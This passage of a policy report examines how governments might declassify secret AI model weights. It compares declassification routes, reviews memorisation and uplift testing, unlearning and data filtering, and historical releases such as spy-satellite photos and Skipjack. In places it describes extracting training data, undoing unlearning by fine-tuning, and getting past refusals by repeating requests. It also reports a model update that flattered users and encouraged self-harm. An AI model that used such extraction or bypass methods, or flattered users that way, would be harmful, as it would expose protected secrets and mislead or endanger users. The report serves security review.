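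Some agencies are using AI to get through their backlogs. The State Department has far more diplomatic cables to review than its staff can read, so in 2022 it began piloting AI-assisted review. It published the first cables from this process in late 2023 and had reviewed 450,000 by June 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. The CIA showed the Public Interest Declassification Board several of its own AI tools in July 2025. But only 18.6 percent of agencies in a survey reported by the Office of Government Information Services used AI or machine learning to process information requests.

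Developers typically train a system of this kind on documents that human reviewers have released or withheld, and it learns which words and subjects go with each decision. It can then sort new documents and leave the doubtful ones to people. This suits diplomatic cables because there are many of them, they have a fairly regular format, and a person can read any cable to check the result.

None of this is easy to apply to weights. The software would need to learn from a large collection of weights files that reviewers have released or withheld, and no such collection exists. A reviewer also can't check the software's answer by reading the file. A secret in a model may appear only in response to particular questions, so someone has to run the model and try to draw it out. Wrongly releasing a model could also do more harm than wrongly releasing a single cable, because it could expose material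 from thousands of reports and give people a dangerous tool.

AI-assisted review could still help indirectly, because most of a language model's training data is text. Suppose the State Department fine-tuned a model on 100,000 secret cables and later used AI to help declassify all of them. The cables would no longer be a reason to keep the weights secret, although the model's abilities might be. This would work only if the department had kept a complete list of the cables it used. If even one remained secret, reviewers would have to find out whether the model could reveal it.

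### Which routes are fast enough

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI models) falls by a factor of about 13 each year. If that rate holds, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year, $6 in two years and less than 50 cents in three.

The actual fall in cost may be slower. The figure also measures the cost of using AI, so it is only indirect evidence of how soon a public model would match a secret one. A model trained on submarine recordings that only the Navy has could stay ahead of public models for many years. But if a secret model's main advantage is a general skill such as writing software, a fall this fast would probably let cheap public models match it within two or three years.

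The table below compares the routes for the version of Lantern that the official classified on 1 March 2027. It assumes that a journalist requests the weights on 1 March 2028 and that the agency still has them.

| Route | When the weights could come out |
|---|---|
| Discretionary release | At any time |
| Event in the classification guide | When makers have fixed the flaws and an equal public model exists, perhaps 2029 |
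| Mandatory review, if the agency agrees | By March 2029 |
| Mandatory review, if the agency agrees on appeal | By about July 2029 |
| Fixed date in the classification guide | March 2037 |
| ISCAP, after a ten-year wait | About 2039 |
| ISCAP, after a 21-year wait | About 2050 |
| Automatic declassification | End of 2052 |
| Automatic declassification after an exemption | Usually by the end of 2077 |

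Only three routes are likely to release Lantern while it is still useful: discretionary release, the event in the guide, and a successful request to the agency. The agency largely controls all three, although the President or, for an intelligence model, the Director of National Intelligence could also order a release. A lawsuit or a recommendation from the board might persuade one of them to act sooner, but neither has a reliable timetable. ISCAP, the main independent check on the agency's judgement, would probably reach the case after Lantern's classification had expired.

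When officials classify a model that they want to become public in time, they therefore need to choose a declassification event likely to happen within a few years and arrange for the agency to keep the weights until then.

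## Testing whether a weights file can be released

A reviewer has to decide whether publishing a model's weights would still do damage. The reviewer can't black out the sensitive parts of a weights file as they could with a document, because training spreads what a model learns across billions of numbers, and each number helps to produce many unrelated answers. Researchers have traced some knowledge to particular neurons and modules, according to *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), but nobody can reliably identify the weights that hold a given secret and show that no others hold it.

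The reviewer therefore has to run the model to check whether it contains secret data, gives people a dangerous ability, or reveals how the state works. For example, Project Lantern, the invented model that finds flaws in power-station software, might have memorised nothing from the agency's secret list of flaws and still be dangerously good at finding new ones.

### Whether the model contains secret data

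A model has memorised a passage if it gives that wording an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. The usual test is to give the model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the same words.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports some estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training sequences. The range is wide partly because the estimates depend on the model, dataset and extraction method. Larger models memorise more, as *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) notes, and so do models that see the same text repeatedly. Repetition is a concern in fine-tuning because an agency might train a model on a small set of reports several times, and one informant's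 name might appear in dozens of them.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Given 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each passage, the model wrote the next 50 exactly for 0.74 percent of the passages. At that rate, a model trained on a million secret passages could repeat about 7,400 of them word for word.

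Some matches are only good guesses. When Cooper and colleagues asked for 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages correctly. It also completed about 1.8 percent of similar passages from entries dated after its training data ended, which it should not have memorised, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. An agency could make the same comparison using secret reports written after it trained its model. Without that comparison, a reviewer might reject a harmless model for completing a stock phrase.

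It is much harder to show that a model has memorised nothing than to show that it has memorised something. If a tester tries to extract 3,000 random passages and recovers none, up to 0.1 percent of all passages could still be extractable, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In a training set of a million passages, that would be 1,000. The agency can avoid this sampling problem by testing every secret passage, because it has the training data.

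Even a complete extraction test can miss memorised text. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. They found effectively no memorisation of another book, *Killer Instinct*, so an average rate is weak evidence of whether a model has memorised a particular report.

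Some of the memorised passages were extremely unlikely to appear. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10^-21, a 95 percent chance of seeing the passage requires about 3 × 10^21 attempts. Cooper and colleagues calculate that this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

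That is reassuring if people can only send the model questions, but less so if they have its weights. Anyone with the file can calculate the probability the model assigns to a sentence, without waiting for the model to write it. A foreign intelligence service that suspected five officials of spying could put each name into the same sentence and compare the probabilities. The result would be weak evidence, but it might be enough to start an investigation.

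People with the weights can also train the model further. Researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that the model had learned earlier, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). A reviewer therefore needs to repeat the extraction tests after further training, and look for paraphrases as well as exact copies, because a reworded report can still identify an informant.

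### Whether the model gives people a dangerous ability

Uplift is what a model lets people do beyond what they could already do with public tools. If Lantern finds 40 flaws in a test program and the best public model finds 38, Lantern's uplift on that test is small, even if both results are alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar measure, marginal risk, as one way to decide whether to publish a model's weights.

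OpenAI used this approach before publishing gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers made the model as capable as they could in biology, to imitate what a malicious user might do, and compared it with public models. On a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Leading open-weight models from China performed about as well. Judging by this test, publishing gpt-oss added little to what people could already download.

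Such thorough testing is rare. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

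High test scores also don't always mean that a model helps people in practice. OpenAI's o3, which Los Alamos installed on its Venado supercomputer, beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that AI made much less difference in a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Half of them could use mid-2025 frontier models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. After eight weeks, 5.2 percent of the AI group had completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

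The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered participants or helped them a lot. The models are also well over a year old, so the trial is weak evidence that a current model would be safe.

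AI helped novices more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little knowledge of biology answered questions and did programming tasks with or without AI. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study, reported that novices with AI beat trained experts on several tests. Lantern's work is also done on a computer, so its test scores are probably a better guide to its uplift than a biology model's scores would be to that model's uplift.

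An agency would need people with security clearances for any trial of a secret model. Los Alamos has already taken part in a pilot of this kind. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes how laboratory employees with no experience of such work tried to modify bacteria to produce a particular peptide. An eight-week trial for every new version of a model would be too slow, so the agency would have to use computer-based tests for most reviews and save human trials for the most worrying abilities.

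### How far public models are behind

Uplift depends on which public models the reviewer compares the government's model with. The fairest comparison is usually with the best open-weight model, because people can alter it and run it in private, as they could with the government's model after release. Releasing a model that only matches a closed one could still provide uplift, because the company that hosts the closed model can block dangerous requests.

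Several groups measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Epoch AI compared overall ability on its own index, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model released in June.

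| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Overall ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Overall ability, best US open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

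These figures suggest that people can usually download a model as good as a leading closed one within three to seven months. The gap may be larger on tests that developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. None of these comparisons include the stronger models that companies have but haven't released.

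A reviewer can learn little from the gap about a specialised ability, such as recognising submarines from the Navy's own recordings, so the reviewer needs to test the ability that made the model secret.

Public models may already give out some information that the government restricts. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of models from four leading US developers. Each model produced what was probably export-controlled technical data for at least one category of military equipment, even though the testers didn't try to bypass its safeguards. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the data was accurate. Still, showing that a government model can answer a restricted question isn't enough to show uplift over public models.

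Comparing each model only with the latest public one can miss risk that builds up over several releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if every release adds a little risk, the total can become large even though each step looks acceptable. A government release could become part of the next reviewer's baseline. Reviewers could reduce this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed older one, such as the best open-weight model of December 2026.

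### Whether the model reveals how the state works

A model can reveal an agency's methods, interests or sources without repeating a secret report. If a model trained to read satellite images is unusually good at recognising one country's missile launchers, a rival can infer that the agency has many pictures of them. If it does badly on a new type of launcher, the rival may learn what the agency has missed.

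The closest evidence comes from commercial models. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) showed that people can recover some of the examples developers use late in training to teach a language model how to behave. The researchers prompted models with the markers that separate turns in a conversation, which appear mostly in those examples. Searching only for exact copies missed at least nine-tenths of the training material in the models' output.

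For an intelligence agency, such examples might be questions that analysts often ask, with answers written by experienced staff. They would show what the agency wants to know and how it weighs evidence, even if the agency removed every name. If a model's answers always called for checking a defector's story against intercepted phone calls, they would reveal something about how the agency checks its sources.

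A rival could learn more by comparing a fine-tuned model with the public model the agency started from. It could ask both models the same thousands of questions and study where the answers differ. A reviewer could run this test before release by giving both models to people who know nothing about the programme. They would have a month to write down everything they could infer about the agency. The agency's staff would then check which guesses were right and whether they mattered.

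This is probably the hardest of the three questions to answer. The agency can look for each report it used in training, but it has no list of everything a clever outsider might infer. The agencies that supplied the training data may also need to read the results, because a detail that means nothing to the Army could expose an NSA method.

### Removing secrets from a model

If a model fails any of these tests, the agency can try to remove the problem. The quickest method is unlearning, which trains a finished model to do badly on the material it should forget while keeping its other abilities. For instance, an agency could make Lantern unlearn the list of unfixed flaws, then check that it still writes good code.

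Current unlearning methods are unreliable once people have the weights. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have repeatedly undone leading methods with a few dozen steps of further training. In independent tests, even the most resistant methods lasted only several hundred steps. An attack thousands of steps long may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Distance Is Not Enough*, published in August 2026, notes that modest extra training brings unlearned knowledge back, which suggests that unlearning suppresses the knowledge without removing it.

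*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a more durable unlearning method, but warns against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety, because its tests didn't cover every way to recover the removed knowledge. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) describes how a model's performance on the remaining data can also get worse as developers repeat the process to remove more. For now, an agency shouldn't publish a model whose safety depends on unlearning.

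Filtering the data before training works better, because the model never sees the filtered material. Casper and colleagues report that in recent experiments, filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and that one method used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. But one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. The effect seems to last longer when filtering removes whole fields of science instead of narrow topics. A model can also look up what it doesn't know. One model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when it had a textbook or paper containing the answer.

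Filtering training data works better for removing government secrets than for removing dangerous abilities. An agency's secret reports normally carry classification markings, so software can find most of them, although it would miss unmarked copies. But a model may gain a dangerous ability from thousands of harmless documents. Zhang and Henderson recount that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work. Removing every secret report from a model's training data wouldn't stop the model from doing something similar.

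The safest remedy is to retrain the model using only unclassified data. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes retraining without the unwanted data as exact unlearning, but says it often costs too much to be practical. Retraining would be much cheaper for a fine-tuned model like Lantern, because the agency could start from the original public model and repeat only the fine-tuning. The new version would contain nothing from the secret list of flaws, though it might be worse at finding similar flaws.

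The agency would also have to keep the secret model's answers out of the new training data. Developers often train one model on another's answers, a method called distillation. *Extracting alignment data in open models* found that this can pass on some of the first model's training data, so an engineer who used the secret version of Lantern to write practice problems for the public version might pass on some of the flaws.

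Clean retraining almost completely answers the question about secret data, but the reviewer would still have to test what the new model can do and whether the choice of training data reveals what interests the agency.

### The security case for keeping weights secret

Even good tests can miss something, and nobody can take back published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done this with the published weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

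Safeguards offer little protection after release, because users can switch off filters and train the model not to refuse. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight models that people have altered to remove safeguards. Sometimes no alteration is needed. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI repeated the requests a few times until the model complied.

People may also discover new abilities after a release. In late October 2026, when the weights of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 were already public, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A reviewer who had approved the release without thinking of this test could not have recalled the weights. New prompting or fine-tuning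 techniques could also make a model more dangerous than it was when tested.

Even a short delay can be valuable. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. If the government kept Lantern secret for six more months, power companies might fix many of the flaws it could find before attackers got the weights.

The main reply is that this protection shrinks as public models catch up. If open-weight models match today's best closed models in three to seven months, keeping a general skill secret for ten years protects very little after the first year or so. Attackers would use the public models instead, while researchers and companies still couldn't use the government's model.

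This reply is convincing for general skills such as programming. It is weaker for sudden advances, because open-weight models may not keep up. AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The reply doesn't apply to memorised secrets, such as informants' names.

The security case supports keeping a model secret for as long as it contains dangerous secrets or has a dangerous ability that public models lack.

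### What a reviewer should ask for

Before signing a release, a reviewer should ask for:

- a complete list of the classified training data, showing which items are still secret
- memorisation tests of every passage that is still secret, compared with similar reports the model has never seen, and repeated after further training
- tests of what the model can do after a skilled team has removed its safeguards and made it as dangerous as it can
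- results for the best open-weight and closed models on the same tests
- a report by people outside the programme on what the weights reveal about the agency
- written agreement from each agency whose secrets went into the model.

The testers shouldn't report to the people who built the model or to those who want to keep it secret. The reviewer should consider the most damaging secret the model could reveal as well as the average result. A model that could repeat 1 percent of an agency's travel forms might be safe to publish, but one that could repeat a single informant's name would not be.

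A reviewer can never be certain that a model is safe to release, so the standard has to depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that publishing a model would bring the public 1 unit of benefit if all went well and 100 units of harm if it did serious damage. If p is the probability of damage, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm when (1 − p) × 1 is greater than p × 100, so p must be less than 1 in 101, or just under 1 percent. These numbers are invented, and officials will rarely know the real ones, but the same reasoning explains why a reviewer might accept a 5 percent chance of minor embarrassment and refuse a much smaller chance of exposing an informant. If people can already download a model that would let them do the same harm, publishing adds much less than 100 units of harm, and the reviewer can accept a higher p.

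A reviewer can mistakenly release a model or mistakenly withhold one. Releasing a model that should have stayed secret could get an informant killed, give attackers a new tool or ruin an intelligence method that took years to develop. The government can sometimes limit the damage by moving the informant or fixing the software, but it can't recover the weights.

Refusing to release a harmless model does less harm in any one case than releasing a dangerous one, and it is easier to correct. But the mistake is harder to notice, because nobody can name the researcher who would have made a discovery with the model or the power company that would have used it to find a flaw. Delay adds to the loss because the model soon becomes outdated. A reviewer who refuses should therefore record which test the model failed and set a date to repeat it, preferably within a year. If the model failed only because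 no public model could match it, the second review might need little more than a new comparison.

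## Past releases of secret technology and what science gained

There is no public record of a government declassifying an AI model, but governments have released other secret technology, including spy-satellite photographs, a cipher, results from fusion experiments and a tool for taking software apart. Outsiders got the object or method itself, rather than a history of it.

### Spy-satellite photographs

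Between 1960 and 1972 the United States photographed much of the world from satellites called CORONA, ARGON and LANYARD, which dropped capsules of exposed film to Earth. In February 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 of these photographs, which had been secret for 23 to 35 years.

The fullest account of the release of satellite images is *Declassification's Great Leap Forward* (Ruffner, 1996), written by a CIA historian who worked on the release. It begins in 1992, when Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, set up a task force to study releasing the images. By early 1994 the task force had concluded that this posed no threat, because the satellites had long been obsolete.

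Officials also began to worry that releasing the photographs would confirm that the United States had spied on friendly countries for decades. The satellites had also photographed the United States, which might look like domestic spying. The most persistent worry was that if the agencies released these images, they might not be able to refuse requests for newer ones. By June 1994 government lawyers had advised that only the President could declassify a satellite system, and the CIA's plans for a public conference stalled.

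Vice President Al Gore, who had promoted environmental research as a senator, restarted the release. The White House was already preparing a general order on 25-year-old records, and Gore pushed for a separate order for the photographs. Hernandez reported in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher that a task force had been studying environmental uses of such images since the spring of 1992. The CIA's 1995 announcement, *President Orders Declassification of Historic Satellite Imagery*, cited the images' value to environmental science in its headline.

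The White House's *Executive Order 12951* (1995) released images from only some spy satellites. It kept the rest secret until the Director of Central Intelligence decided otherwise, although it required a review of images from similar obsolete satellites within five years. It also didn't cover intelligence reports based on the photographs. The government released the photographs in bulk, but to publish about 350 pages of documents for the conference, a team from several agencies spent two weeks reading them line by line, and the acting director then had to approve the result.

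More photographs followed in 2002. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which distributes the images, dates a third release to 2011 in its *Declassified Satellite Imagery*. That release added more than 670,000 scenes from satellites that flew between 1971 and 1984.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Global 0.05° Grid-Based Dataset of Keyhole Imagery*, counted about 1.43 million scenes in the archive of Keyhole satellite photographs. They describe it as the only global source of high-resolution images of the Earth's surface from the 1960s to the 1980s, since civilian satellites began later and recorded much less detail. Glaciologists have used overlapping photographs to work out the former height of Himalayan glaciers and how much ice they have lost. Other researchers have traced deforestation, shifting rivers and the growth of cities.

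Declassified spy satellite photographs have helped both archaeologists and ecologists. In the 1920s Antoine Poidebard, a Jesuit missionary, surveyed the Syrian desert region from a biplane and recorded 116 Roman forts, which he thought formed a north-south border. Dartmouth's *Cold War Spy Satellites Reveal Ancient Roman Forts* (2023) describes how researchers found another 396 forts in the declassified photographs. These ran from east to west, which contradicted Poidebard's explanation. The World (2020) reported that a researcher had compared old and new images of the steppe and found 14 percent fewer marmot burrows, a decline she attributed to Soviet-era farming.

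The photographs have also become training data. *AI-ming backwards* (Pistola, Orrù and colleagues, 2025) retrained an image-recognition model on CORONA photographs of Abu Ghraib, a district west of Baghdad. Farming, canals and building had completely destroyed 38 percent of the ancient sites studied there, so modern images no longer showed them. The retrained model identified four sites that archaeologists had missed, and fieldwork confirmed all four. Officials in 1995 expected the photographs to be used for environmental research, but they could hardly have planned for this use. Officials considering whether to release an AI model will probably also overlook some of the most important benefits.

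### The Skipjack cipher and the Clipper chip

Skipjack is a cipher, a method of scrambling data, that the NSA designed in the 1980s. In 1993 the government announced that Skipjack would be part of the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that would still let the police listen in. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This field contained the key to the conversation, encrypted with a second key that the government held. An officer with a warrant could use the second key to recover the first and decrypt the call.

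The Escrowed Encryption Standard used a secret cipher on a tamper-resistant chip. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the surrounding system without seeing the cipher, and described it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994). The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from other data, to check that the access field, which police used to recover the key, was genuine. A random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing this check, so a computer could keep trying random fields until one worked. The call would then go ahead, but the police would recover a useless key.

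The flaw let two people use the government's own cipher to hold a conversation the police couldn't decrypt, but it didn't let an eavesdropper break a conversation, The New York Times (1994) reported. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had issued the standard, defended the design, saying that the system still gave users very secure communications while letting agencies benefit from lawful wiretaps (NIST, 1994). Few people ever bought Clipper devices, but privacy campaigners and companies had already opposed the scheme before Blaze found the flaw.

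In June 1998, the NSA declassified Skipjack, a cipher it had designed about a decade earlier, and KEA, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. According to the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998), the release was meant to let companies make reasonably priced security products that worked with Fortezza, an encryption card used in military messaging.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave a less flattering explanation in *Crypto-Gram* (1998). He argued that the NSA couldn't install the cards and their readers fast enough, and that the messaging system accepted no other ciphers. The NSA therefore had to either let people send messages without encryption or put Skipjack into ordinary software, where it would be much harder to keep secret. Schneier was inferring the motive, and he admitted he didn't know why the cards were late. In both accounts, though, the NSA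 released Skipjack because it needed more people to use it.

Outside cryptographers began publishing their analysis within about a day of Skipjack's release. Within a year, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had found an attack that was faster than trying every key, though it worked only on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling. They looked for changes in the output that could never result from a particular change in the input, and ruled out any key that would imply one. This method became a standard way of testing other ciphers. The team also broke a version of Skipjack that left out three of its several hundred basic operations, which fits Schneier's early judgement that the design was sound but "very fragile".

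The release of Skipjack gave researchers a rare look at how the NSA designed ciphers. *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* (Schneier, 1998) called it a watershed for public code-breaking research. But Schneier thought the NSA was unlikely to have used its most secret ideas in the design, because it knew that adversaries could get hold of devices containing Skipjack.

Blaze needed only a working device, much as an outsider can find some faults in an AI model by asking it questions. Cryptographers who later studied why Skipjack resisted attack needed access to the cipher itself.

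### Laser fusion

In laser fusion, powerful lasers compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse and release energy. Some of the physics also applies to hydrogen bombs, so the US government treated much of the work as nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Commission's *WNP-35 Classification Bulletin* (1970) covered experiments that used lasers to compress materials. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published some of their ideas in the 1970s and later reported their progress in general terms, but significant parts of their experiments and models stayed secret.

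In December 1993, the Department of Energy decided to release more of its laser fusion research. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that researchers in other countries were publishing results that often duplicated earlier secret American ones. The department's new leader, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, also wanted openness, and she began a speech published in *Openness* (O'Leary, 1993) by saying that the Cold War was over. A later department review lists the fusion information alongside much more embarrassing disclosures, including that the government had kept a fifth of its nuclear tests secret.

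The department said that 70 percent of research in the field had been secret and that 20 percent would stay secret because it related to weapons. One fusion advocate thought both the 70 percent figure and the amount of declassification were exaggerated.

In November 1995 John Lindl of Livermore published a survey, about 90 pages long, of American work on inertial confinement fusion. Sublette's *Review of ICF Article* calls the US programme the world's largest. Researchers elsewhere could now check and build on results they would otherwise have had to rediscover. In December 2022 Livermore produced more fusion energy than its lasers had delivered to the target, but it is hard to say how much declassification contributed, because Livermore's own scientists had always been able to use the secret results.

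Of these cases, this is the closest to a model trained on nuclear data. The department released the parts useful for energy research and withheld the parts related to weapons. It could do this because the information was in separate reports and calculations, unlike the contents of a weights file.

### Ghidra

Ghidra is a program for studying other software without its source code, the instructions that programmers write. It translates the version of a program that a computer runs into code that people can read. Security staff use it to work out what a virus does, and attackers can use it to look for flaws.

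The NSA developed Ghidra, a tool for analyzing compiled software, for more than a decade before releasing it in March 2019. WikiLeaks had revealed its existence two years earlier by publishing CIA documents that mentioned it. Companies already sold similar tools, some for thousands of dollars, so the release gave attackers little they couldn't buy. The release could also help the NSA, because students could learn to use Ghidra before applying for jobs there and outsiders could improve it.

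Soon after Ghidra's public release, outsiders reported bugs in it, including a security hole, and programmers have since contributed many improvements. The first public version lacked a debugger, a tool for examining a program while it runs, but the NSA added one in 2021. Universities and security companies now use Ghidra widely.

Ghidra is more like an AI model than the photographs or the cipher are, because anyone who downloads it can use it. But the NSA's reviewers could check Ghidra for secrets by reading its source code, which isn't possible with a model's weights.

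### Public-key cryptography

With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could communicate securely. Public-key cryptography lets someone publish one key for encrypting messages and keep another secret for decrypting them, so even strangers can communicate securely. It now protects most online shopping and banking.

James Ellis of the British agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and soon afterwards Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key. GCHQ kept all of this secret. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed RSA, which is essentially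 Cocks's method.

GCHQ made its work public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then the method had been in textbooks for years, so the disclosure settled who had found it first but gave cryptographers almost no new mathematics. Secrecy delayed the credit by more than two decades, but the public had the method within about four years of Cocks finding it because other people discovered it independently.

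Even that short delay may have mattered, since researchers could have started working on the method in 1973. GCHQ made little use of its discovery at first, partly because computers were slow. People outside government turned the same ideas into digital signatures and secure websites. If a government secretly finds a better way to train AI models, outsiders may well find it too, but the government could miss uses that a larger community would have noticed.

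### What secrecy orders did to later inventions

A study of wartime patents gives some idea of how much research secrecy prevented, which individual cases can't show. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, including work on radar, codes and synthetic rubber. These were about one in every 25 patent applications. In November 1945, the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

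Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to estimate the harm done by secrecy. Comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading, because officials tended to choose important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret patents more often than they cited ordinary ones of the same type and year.

Gross therefore compared long periods of secrecy with short ones. An invention from 1940 could remain secret for about five years, while one from early 1945 might be secret for only a few months. For each filing year, he measured the gap between secret and open patents in the same technical class, then checked whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. He also examined about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. These might show a similar pattern if the results were explained by which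 inventions officials chose.

Across all the patents, Gross found no clear effect on whether anyone later cited an invention. But the effect was substantial for inventors who weren't contractors for the government's wartime research office. Their secret inventions filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the comparison with open patents. Patents that officials had considered keeping secret but left open showed no such pattern.

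The loss was concentrated in patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. People eventually returned to the ideas, but the work they would have done in the meantime was never done.

Companies with a high share of secret patents were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without government research contracts. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 or 1946 catalogues, compared with about 10 percent of terms from ordinary patents.

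The secrecy orders seem to have kept the ideas out of public view, since new technical words from secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945. Fields with many secret patents grew quickly after the war, so the total damage to innovation may have been limited. However, patents listed their citations only from 1947, so Gross may have missed some early follow-on work.

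de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, found a larger effect in peacetime. They studied secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so they looked one step back, at the older patents on which the secret inventions had built. They matched these with similar older patents whose successors had stayed open. While a secrecy order was in force, follow-on inventions were 40 percent lower, and some of the loss continued after it ended. The pattern also held for companies outside the defence industry. Matching can't completely rule out other differences between military and civilian technology, but the two studies use different methods and point the same way.

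The main implication for AI is that even temporary secrecy can do lasting harm. Outside researchers who can't study a model can't adapt it to a new problem, work out how it does something unusual, or use it to train a better one. The average secrecy order in the later study lasted about four years. Four years before December 2026, ChatGPT had only just come out, so a model kept secret for that long could be left out of several generations of research.

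Researchers will lose little when an agency withholds a model if a public one does nearly the same job. They will lose much more if the withheld model was trained on unique experimental data, such as decades of tests at Los Alamos. Gross's results can't give a percentage for either case, because a patent explains an invention in words and a weights file doesn't, and because some of the harm to wartime companies came from losing the right to sell their inventions. Gross also left out the patents from the atomic bomb project, so the study provides little evidence about models containing nuclear secrets.

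Gross found no detectable fall in later citations of work by government contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with other trusted firms. This suggests that giving approved outside researchers access to a secret model might also preserve some follow-on research. But contractors also had a government customer and better contacts, so sharing may not fully explain the result.

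### Why the releases happened

The table compares the five releases.

| Release | Time secret | Who decided | What prompted it | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 23 to 35 years | The President | The Vice President's support, an obsolete system and scientific interest | Images from other satellites, and most reports based on the photographs |
| Skipjack | About a decade | NSA | A need for cheap compatible products | The NSA's other secret ciphers |
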